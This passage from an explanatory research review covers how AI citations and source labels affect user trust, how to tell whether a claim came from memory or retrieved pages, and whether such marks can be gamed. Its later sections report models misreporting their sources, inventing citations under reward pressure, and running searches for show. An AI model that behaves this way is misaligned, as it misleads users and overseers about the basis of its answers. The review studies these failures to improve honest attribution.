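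Lower trust may also have been the right response. Li and Aral put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so a reader who became more doubtful was using the mark as intended. But the researchers measured only trust and willingness to share, and many of the questions had no simple right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone judged the answers better. In the car-buying experiment described earlier, red and green numbers improved people's choices but barely changed their ratings of the tool.

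### Citations to random pages

A reference to an unrelated page should be easier to catch than one dead link among several good ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got citations picked at random from pages for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and hovering over it showed the web address.

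Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. That difference is a little puzzling, because a random "[1]" looks exactly like a relevant one until the reader points at it, and participants did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. Perhaps people who caught one random citation trusted later answers less, or the groups differed by chance.

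Participants who checked a citation rated the answer lower, but checking may not have caused the drop. Ding and colleagues recorded who checked and didn't assign anyone to do it. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The theory behind the study predicts this too, because it holds that trusting someone means not monitoring them. An experiment could settle the question by requiring a random half of participants to look at the citations.

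People who checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73, a difference that could be chance). This fits the idea that a citation slightly raises trust in an answer until the reader finds that the cited page has nothing to do with the question.

The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, answered first, and the software then searched Google for pages that matched the answer. The citations therefore didn't show where an answer had come from. These citations, which researchers call post-rationalised, still raised trust.

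### How often people look

Readers rarely open the links, so the reassurance citations give matters more. The table compares four studies, including *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a comparison of several commercial assistants.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Pointing at a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
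| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, ChatGPT | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| The same study, ChatGPT | Pointing at a reference | About 22% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening at least one link | 26% of answers with links |
| Kim and colleagues, supervised sessions | Checking the sources | 64% of answers with sources |

ChatGPT had the highest rates of any assistant in the commercial comparison. Users in that comparison were satisfied even with assistants whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

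The last two rows come from the same researchers. In the supervised sessions, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while they used ChatGPT, and for half of the session they had a list of suggested prompts that included asking for sources. Being watched probably made them more careful. In the online experiment, the average of 26% covers very different habits, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them.

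These rates are compatible with the survey by Warren and colleagues in which nearly 95% of chatbot users said they verify answers some of the time, since that would be true of a person who opens one link in ten.

### When sources improve judgement

The first section described an online experiment by Kim and colleagues in which links changed discernment from negative to positive. The experiment also tested explanations, which were paragraphs of supporting detail like those chatbots usually give. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time.

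| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

An explanation made people agree with Theta more, whether Theta was right or wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a source mark should do.

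Links alone gave the best discernment, but they aren't the best choice for every assistant. With both links and an explanation, people did 6.5 points better than with links alone when Theta was right, and 8.7 points worse when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, the combination would produce more correct decisions than links alone once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Current assistants are right well over 57% of the time on ordinary questions.

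Much of the benefit seems to come from opening the links. The next table combines answers with and without explanations. Every question had only two options, so the published accuracy figures also give the rates of agreement.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 point |
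| Links, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 points |

As in the study by Ding and colleagues, participants chose whether to open the links, so those who did may already have been more careful or better informed. But in this study checking could plausibly have helped, because the links were real and the pages tended to be accurate and relevant, so a reader who opened one could often find the right answer. In the exit questionnaire, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

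Even people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. One reason may be that a link led to a whole page, such as the CIA's profile of Brazil, where the reader had to find the relevant figure. Participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

The links also reassured people. When Theta gave no explanation, they raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 if Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 if it was wrong. When it was wrong, only 32% of those final answers were correct. Participants were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they saw links, whether or not Theta was right.

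Some people also distrust answers without links. In the questionnaire, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources, and one called the absence "a red flag". If an assistant cites only what it has looked up, readers may doubt well-known facts it states from memory because they have no links.

### Contradictions that readers can see

A reader can sometimes catch a mistake without opening a source. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

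The contradictions arose naturally in the AI's text and affected only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways. Still, the drop is larger than the one that links produced on wrong answers. Most people missed the problem, even though they only had to compare two numbers in the same paragraph.

### Search results beside the answer

Readers don't have to click if the evidence is already on the screen. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans nine questions with AI-written answers and asked them to rate each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three had a minor error and three a major one. For the question of what happens if you swallow gum, the minor error was that gum can often block the intestines, and the major one was that it wraps around the organs and causes a tickling sensation, uncontrollable laughter and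 an urge to tell jokes.

One group saw only the answers. A second saw an image of the top three Google results next to each answer. A third had to run a Google search, with the query already typed in.

| | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

When people saw no search results, they rated answers with major errors at the midpoint of the scale. Showing them the results nearly doubled the difference in ratings between true answers and those with minor errors, from 0.32 to 0.62 points. When people searched for themselves, the difference rose to 0.74.

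Displayed results lowered belief in false answers, but only people's own searches raised belief in true ones. The two groups saw results of about the same quality, so Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own claims. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, it limits how much a citation could raise belief in a true answer.

Unlike in ordinary citation, the researchers in this experiment searched for the question rather than the AI's answer. This probably helped readers, because the results could contradict the AI. For about 91% of the questions, the results included a correct answer. An assistant that looks for pages to support what it has already written will tend to find pages that agree with it, as the software in Ding and colleagues' experiment did, so its readers may never see the evidence against the answer.

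Helping people find errors also lowered their opinion of the AI. Participants rated the model itself 3.55 out of 5 without search results and about 3.33 with them, whether or not they had searched.

### Adding a hedge to a citation

If most readers ignore links, a hedge might prompt them to look. In the experiment with 404 people and medical questions, the hedge "I'm not sure, but" made people more likely to do their own searches. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested hedges together with citations that either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. Participants could press a "View Source" button before deciding whether to adopt each answer.

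| | Matching citation | Mismatched citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted without a hedge | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Adopted with a hedge | 56.7% | 50.0% |

Participants checked the source for 30% of the answers without a hedge and 70% of those with one. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge made people reject answers with mismatched citations but had little effect when the citation matched. If they are right, the result is very useful, because a short phrase could lead readers to discount bad citations without discounting good ones.

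This was a pilot study with only six participants. Each percentage in the table is based on 60 answers. The hedge reduced adoptions by 6 when the citation was mismatched and by 4 when it matched, so the claimed difference is two answers.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when people didn't open the source, they adopted nearly every answer if the source didn't match it but only about 60% if it did, although they couldn't have seen the difference. The paper also doesn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers. Half of the AI's answers were right, so rejecting an answer with a bad citation may have been a mistake.

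The rise in checking is the most believable finding because it is large and consistent with the bigger medical experiment. It suggests that readers could sensibly use hedges to decide when to check an answer and citations to find where to check it.

### An assistant that links to the page

People who write policy reports have a stake in whether an answer is right, which laboratory participants mostly lack. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of an assistant built for these writers. AVA answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Its citations link to the exact page, with the supporting passage highlighted, and pointing at a citation shows a preview of the passage. If the library doesn't contain enough evidence, AVA declines to answer, explains why and suggests another way to ask.

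More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part over several months in 2025, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them. Seventeen rated the citation feature's usefulness 5 out of 5, and the other three rated it 4. One participant contrasted AVA with assistants that give "a couple of links at the bottom, and good luck". The interviewees typically checked a source only when a claim was surprising or included a number, which is close to what a designer would want. None reported finding a citation that didn't match its claim.

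AVA's refusals showed users the limits of its library. AVA declined between 40% and 70% of questions when the library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after it grew to more than 4,000. Several interviewees took a refusal as a sign of honesty or a hint of a gap in the research. Others found it annoying, and one warned that after enough refusals, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Google is a less selective source, so the benefit of refusing depends on how often AVA does it.

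AVA's designers also meant it to answer from the library or not at all, so users don't need a mark for claims from memory. This suits a specialist tool better than a general assistant, which people expect to know basic facts such as the boiling point of water.

The study is weak evidence that AVA's users make better judgements, because it didn't measure whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Four of the six researchers worked at the World Bank, and a fifth was an intern there. The interviewees had agreed to a follow-up, and people who liked the tool were probably more likely to agree. In the randomised part of the study, people with access to AVA reported saving no more time through AI than people on a waiting list. Those who used it in more than one session reported saving more, but they had chosen to come back, and the result was not statistically significant by the usual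 threshold.

Some of the trust in AVA also came from reassurance. Interviewees trusted the World Bank's name before they opened any page, and one said that using its reports saved him from worrying that he hadn't done enough research. That trust may be reasonable for a library of official reports, but it would be less reasonable if the same design drew on the open web, where a neat excerpt can come from a propaganda site.

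### Evidence at a glance

An exact excerpt helps mainly by making an answer quick to check. The table applies the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, again assuming that checking catches every error and that a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question.

| How the citation appears | Time to check | Worth checking if the answer's chance of being right is below |
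|---|---|---|
| A link to a long report | 3 minutes | 85% |
| A link to an ordinary page | 1 minute | 95% |
| The relevant line, next to the answer | 10 seconds | About 99% |

When an assistant is fairly reliable, users can therefore reasonably save time by ignoring its links. Telling them to check more won't change that, but quoting "Sunday: 10 am to 5 pm" from the museum's website under the answer might. Users can then see at once whether the assistant gave Saturday's hours by mistake.

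The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Links helped most when people opened them, and search results helped when they were already in view. But no study here gave one group a bare link and another the supporting line, with both right and wrong answers, so we can only infer the benefit of an excerpt from separate experiments. PaperTrail, which matched claims to passages for NASA researchers, suggests that more evidence on the screen doesn't always change what busy people do.

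An excerpt can also mislead. A line about Sunday hours may come from a page that is years out of date, or from a section about a different branch. The assistant should show the name of the site, the date and enough surrounding text to make clear what the excerpt refers to. When it finds nothing that supports a claim, it should leave the citation out, because even an irrelevant one can raise trust. Showing a credible page that disagrees would also help, since Nahar and colleagues' participants got better at spotting errors when they saw results that the AI hadn't chosen to support its answer.

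## Can an assistant tell which source it used?

An assistant can usually tell that it ran a search, but not which of its claims came from the search. A source label such as "museum website" could mean three different things, some much harder to establish than others.

| What the mark might mean | In the museum example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ran a search | It looked up the museum | The software's log |
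| The page supports the claim | The website gives 1887 as the founding year | A reader, or a program that compares the two |
| The page influenced the claim | The assistant wrote 1887 because of the website | An experiment on the model |

### What logs and pages can show

Logs are a reliable record of searches because the software around the model runs them and can record every query and result. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such records in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. These records make it possible to label an answer "I searched the web" truthfully with almost no extra work.

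How much the mark means depends on the assistant. When Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A log can also show a mixture of memory and search. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on websites that hadn't come up in its searches. It had apparently recalled the addresses, which failed to load more often. A page that does load is still a live source, even if the model recalled its address from memory.

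Amani and colleagues split assistants' answers into single claims and had language models check each claim against the pages the assistant had cited or retrieved. Between 30% and 46% of claims had support in the citation right after them. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages the assistant had retrieved but never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. Those claims probably came from memory or reasoning, and they scored lowest for factual accuracy.

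A page can support a claim without being its source. As Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) write in *AX is the New AEO*, "Logs show what the agent read, not what the answer used." They had a language model label each part of an agent's answers to shoppers' questions, and it attributed only 7–10% of the finished answers to memory. But it could choose "memory" only when nothing the agent had retrieved could have supplied the content. A fact that was both on a retrieved page and in the agent's memory therefore counted for the page, so 7–10% is closer to a minimum. The researchers work for ora, a company that scores websites on how easily AI agents can read them, so they have an interest in finding that memory matters little.

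### Changing the page and asking again

Abbas and colleagues found a way to test influence directly, by editing the pages. Their method has four steps.

1. Give the model a question and some retrieved passages, and let it answer with citations.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
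4. Ask the same question again.

Suppose the assistant says the museum was founded in 1887, and the retrieved pages agree. The researchers change every 1887 in the pages to 1862 and ask again.

| The new answer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| "Founded in 1862" | The model used the pages |
| "Founded in 1887" | The model used its memory |
| "Founded in the 19th century" | Nothing, so the researchers discard the case |

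They also discard a case if the year appears in the question, because the model could have read it there.

The table shows results for six open models, each tested on 800 questions. Model size is in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Size | Testable claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 44% |
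| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 15.7% | 94% |

The two smallest models often left out citations. The other four added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the pages, so the citations were almost no help in telling where a claim came from. In one case, the edited pages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two of the pages that contradicted it.

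Small details of the method can change the result a lot. An early version left the titles unedited, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as memory. Fixing this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the year.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
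|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model with a vague memory of a Victorian museum may accept 1890 from a page but reject 1740. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so tests with larger changes partly measure how well a model resists implausible evidence. The smallest change is closest to ordinary use, where pages are rarely wrong by a century. These models therefore have no single rate of answering from memory, and the range of 1.2% to 15.7% applies only to the middle setting.

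In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date from the edited page and the date from memory, with a note that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the page. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. Three people labelled 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority vote matched those labels 83% of the time. When it didn't match, the majority nearly always thought that the model had used memory and the test had missed it.

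### Two meanings of influence

Researchers can test whether a page affected a model's answer by removing the page or by editing it, but the two tests can give opposite results. Say the model remembers the year as 1887 and the museum's website also gives 1887. If the researchers remove the page, the model still answers 1887, so the page seems to have made no difference. If they change the year on the page to 1862, the model answers 1862, so the page seems to have decided the answer.

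Abbas and colleagues examined 425 claims for the 7-billion-parameter model. The model could produce 220 of them without any pages, but it followed the edited page anyway for 191 of those. The two tests would therefore probably disagree on roughly 45% of the claims.

The better test depends on what the reader wants to know. Removing the museum's website tests whether the assistant would have said 1887 without it, which matters to a reader who wants a second opinion on the website. Editing the website tests whether the assistant would have repeated a mistake there, which matters to a reader who worries that the website is wrong. Neither reader can learn this from a label that reads only "museum website".

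### Why a support check can't find claims from memory

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim doesn't show whether the model took the claim from that page or from memory. A model that produces the year 1887 from memory and then looks for a page to cite will tend to pick one that gives 1887. A model that takes the year from that page will cite it too. Even a perfect checker couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the claim and the page are identical in both.

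Abbas and colleagues tried several small language models as checkers, and none was much better than chance at finding claims from memory. This is weaker support for the argument than they suggest. After the edit, a claim from memory contradicts its cited page, so a competent checker should have caught it easily. For the 7-billion model, the cited page contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the pages. The result is therefore better evidence about these particular checkers than about support checks in general. The argument holds for ordinary, unedited pages without the experiment.

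### Comparing the model with and without the pages

A better method is to run the model over the same answer twice, once with the retrieved pages and once without, and compare the probabilities it computes for the next word at the point where the year appears. Here are two invented cases.

| | Probability of "1887" with the pages | Without the pages | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous museum | 99% | 90% | Memory could have supplied it |
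| Obscure museum | 99% | 2% | The pages supplied it |

If the pages barely change the probabilities, the model already had the fact. Abbas and colleagues measured how well this comparison identifies claims from memory. The AUC averaged 0.79 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing whole sentences instead of the single disputed number gave about 0.70, and removing one passage at a time gave 0.61.

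The 0.79 is an upper limit for practical use, because the researchers knew which number to look at. When the software had to scan every number in the 7-billion model's answers, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method also measures what the model could have produced from memory, not which source it used. For the famous museum, the model may have taken the year from the page even though it didn't need to. Among claims that the 7-billion model could produce without the pages, the AUC was only 0.65.

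Reading the model's internal activity might work better. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used examples where only one source was available: either the model could recall a name they had removed from the passage, or the passage included a name the model couldn't recall. The classifier scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on new examples of this kind, and 0.77 to 0.81 when the passage and the model's memory conflicted.

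Those results are good, but it is hardest to tell whether a citation is accurate when the page and the model's memory agree. In those cases, the classifier attributed 87% of answers to the page, and the test couldn't show whether it was right. Each model also needs its own classifier. And a signal that software can read inside a model isn't necessarily the one the model uses. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* starts from this open problem.

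### Why most flags would be wrong

A detector with a respectable AUC can still produce mostly false alarms, because claims from memory are a small minority in answers based on a search. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 25% of the rest, which is about what an AUC of 0.79 allows. It would flag 56 claims correctly and 230 wrongly.

| | From memory | From the pages | Total |
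|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 230 | 286 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 690 | 714 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 flags are right, so if the assistant labeled every flagged claim "from memory", about 80% of those labels would be wrong. The detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 25% to 5%, while still catching 70% of the claims from memory, for just over half of its flags to be right.

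Flagging can still be worthwhile in this example if a missed claim does at least about four times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true when a flag only prompts the reader to open a page, but it is hard to justify when the flag is itself a statement about the source. Abbas and colleagues ran a similar calculation with their own detector. Fewer than half of its flags were right on any model at any setting, and they concluded that it isn't accurate enough to use.

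### Citations that follow names

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested for post-rationalised citations, which point to a page that supports a claim but didn't influence it. The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for answering from retrieved documents. The model first answered a question with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto the end of a different document, where it supported nothing, and asked the question again.

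When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the doctored document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The document that originally supported the phrase seems to have stayed in the set, so the model could have taken the fact from there and then added a second citation. The test shows that the model will cite a page because it contains the right words. That is a problem, but it doesn't establish that the model's answers came from memory. The highest figures also come from documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations, so they aren't an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

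van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism that could explain the result. They gave Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion version, a question such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which pieces switched the citation on or off. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself mattered less than they had expected.

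In this model, producing the answer and deciding to cite can be partly separate processes. When the model ends a sentence with "[1]", it may have done something closer to matching names, even though it looks as if it read document 1, found the fact and credited it. Some systems separate these steps completely by writing the answer first and finding pages afterwards, as the chatbot in Ding and colleagues' experiment did. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, however well the pages match the answer.

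### Asking the model

The simplest approach would be to ask the assistant what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but almost never when it was absent.

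| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Most models rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often did, but it also credited the user for answers it would have given anyway. Balanced accuracy averages a model's success rates when a suggestion changed its answer and when it did not. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

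Models may have learned to play down the influence of users' suggestions and to emphasize that of web pages. The only result on long passages supports this possibility. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, credited a passage in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced its answer and in 65% of cases where it hadn't. If assistants do the same with web pages, their main error will be to say "I found this on the website" about facts they already had.

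Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own answers, removed the extra information to see whether it had mattered, corrected the final line of each answer to match, and trained the model on the result. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions and from 0.72 to 0.84 on search tool output. Training on user suggestions alone made its reports about the search tool worse, so a company would have to train on every kind of source its assistant uses. Even after the full training, about one report in six was wrong. In most of the missed cases the researchers examined, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

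The timing of the question also matters. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six open models could keep track of where items in a conversation had come from. They were almost perfect when each trial stood alone, but the pattern of errors changed when the question came after a delay. An assistant may therefore identify its source more accurately as it writes than when a user asks ten messages later.

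### What may not hold for the largest assistants

Abbas and colleagues' largest model has 14 billion parameters, and the leading assistants are probably far larger. Within the Qwen family, larger models drew a greater share of their claims from memory, presumably because they remember more. But companies also train current assistants heavily to search and use what they find, which could lower that share. Finder and colleagues' low estimates for recent agents are weak evidence of this, though their method couldn't detect when an agent relied on memory that agreed with a page. It would be unwise to apply any of these percentages to ChatGPT or Claude.

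The editing test may also get harder to run, since a model that detects a planted date tends to mention both dates. Outsiders can't use the probability comparison on most commercial models because the companies don't release the necessary figures. The companies could run both tests themselves, using their own search results for the editing test.

Zhou and colleagues included recent commercial models, so poor self-reports aren't limited to small models. But the models they trained were all small, and nobody has published a test of whether the same training works on a leading assistant with real search results.

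### Marks that can be truthful today

| Mark | What it takes | Can it be truthful today? |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched the web" | A log | Yes |
| "I didn't look this up" | A log of the whole conversation | Yes |
| "The museum's website gives 5 pm" | A check of the page | Yes, as a statement about the page |
| "None of the pages I read gives this year" | A check of every retrieved page | Mostly, if the checker is good |
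| "I'd have said 1887 without the website" | Asking again without the page | Usually, at extra cost |
| "I got 1887 from the website" | A test of influence | Not reliably |
| "From memory", in an answer that used search | A test of influence | Only as a guess |

The log has to cover the whole conversation because a page from an earlier search may still be in the text the model is working from.

Asking again can be practical. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra answer without the suggestion nearly always led to the same verdict as four, although they call that estimate optimistic. Checking thirty claims this way, with several pages each, would take too many extra answers, but an assistant could do it for a drug dose.

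Wording that describes the page is safer than wording that describes the model. "The museum's website gives 5 pm" is true if the website gives that time, however the model produced its answer. "I found 5 pm on the website" also implies that the page influenced the answer, which the assistant can't verify. If the assistant gives 1887 as a founding year but its search turned up no date, "I didn't find the year on the pages I read" is more accurate than "from memory", because the model may have worked the year out from something else or made it up. The reader also knows not to look for 1887 on those pages.

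## Can source marks be gamed?

Some source marks, such as a note that the assistant ran a search, can be truthful today. Whether they stay truthful depends on what the sender loses by using them falsely. Economists and biologists who study signalling hold that a signal is informative only if a sender who uses it falsely loses more than they gain. Zhang and colleagues point out that polished prose used to roughly meet this condition, because writing well took education and editing. Language models have made polished prose easy to produce, and a phrase like "From the museum's website" could become less informative in the same way.

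### When a false mark pays

Suppose a false mark gains 1 unit of trust, and exposure loses 20. If readers or auditors catch a share *q* of false marks, each one gains 1 − 20*q* units on average. False marking therefore gains trust on average if they catch fewer than 5% of false marks. This threshold is the gain divided by the loss from exposure.

| Cost of exposure (gain = 1) | False marks pay unless the share caught is above |
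|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

Catching 5% of false marks is harder than it sounds. In the earlier experiment with random citations, people pointed at fewer than 10% of the citations they saw. If 10% of readers look and half of those notice a problem, they catch exactly 5%. The loss from exposure may also be much smaller than 20. People who checked a random citation in that experiment trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citation, so exposure seems to have removed the trust the citation had added and little more. If the loss is only 1, false marks produce a net gain unless readers catch every one.

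The phrase "I just checked" is easy to game. An assistant can write it with no effort, and a reader has no way to test it, so *q* is close to zero. An assistant can produce a link to an exact passage just as easily, but a reader can test the link in seconds.

Zhang and colleagues want their evidence score to take effort to produce, through searches and comparisons. Effort alone doesn't separate true marks from false ones, because both require it. If a mark is worth 1 and the effort of making it subtracts 0.5, a false mark that nobody catches still gains 0.5. Their score could be informative because it also requires matching evidence, which should be harder to find for a false claim.

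### What raters reward

False source marks can spread without anyone deciding to cheat. Developers often train assistants on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly. If raters favor answers with citations but don't check them, the assistant learns to cite whether or not the citations are good.

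Ordinary users seem to reward citations, even irrelevant ones. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous assistants with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. A language model then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in around 800 of the conversations. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in predicting the winner, and irrelevant ones 0.27. These are correlations, and a longer search may produce both more citations and a better answer. Still, a reward model trained on those votes would probably score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one.

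Experts are harder to impress with extra citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. With length and content held constant, these judges slightly preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. In a second, much smaller set of expert ratings, an answer with one standard deviation more mismatches between its citations and its reference list was about 10 percentage points less likely to win.

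Developers often replace human raters with AI judges to save money. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, none of which could open the sources, by damaging the reference lists in answers and measuring how the judges' preferences changed. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, though it is the worse fault for a reader who wants to check a claim. Oddly, wrong past years also lowered the judges' preference more than future years did.

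Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect in finished models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants.

| Share of answers with an invented citation | Neutral prompt | Prompt that asks for citations |
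|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9% | 1% |
| Assistant versions | 34% | 74% |

When asked for a longer answer, with no mention of citations, assistant versions invented citations in 45% of cases, so length explains only part of the rise. The fall among base models is less certain, because one added later showed a rise. Naboulsi also built a crude judge that looked at surface features, such as how many citations an answer had and how plausible the author names were. It preferred the assistant version's answer 86% of the time. This preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. When two answers had equally many, the judge preferred one in only 48 of 904 pairs.

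That shows that a careless reward would favour the behaviour, but it doesn't show that a reward caused it. Models may invent citations just because the prompt asked for some. Most of the rise had also appeared by the stage where models learn to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the citations that the study's software flagged as invented were real.

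Reward models can also be biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one, as OpenAI's published ranking does, but all five did the reverse. They were also 22.6% less accurate on average at picking the right answer when it was the hedged one. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that tracked hedging, though the same method didn't work well on flattery. Nobody seems to have run the test with "from memory". If reward models treat the phrase as a hedge, training will tend to remove it.

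Changing the reward can also discourage false confidence. Under simple right-or-wrong scoring, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it does better to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the Brier penalty described earlier from that score. A guess stated with 90% confidence then earns −0.63 on average, while one stated with 10% confidence earns 0.01. False confidence now lowers the reward, which meets the signalling condition, and the paper reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy. The method relies on questions with known answers. An equivalent penalty for false source marks would need a reliable test of where each claim came from, and no such test exists yet for ordinary answers.

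### Searches for show

A search log is harder to fake than a phrase, but a model can learn to run searches it doesn't use. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents whose training rewarded well-formed searches and correct final answers. Some agents settled into repeating one kind of search, and some made searches that had no effect on their reasoning, though they could still truthfully say "I searched the web."

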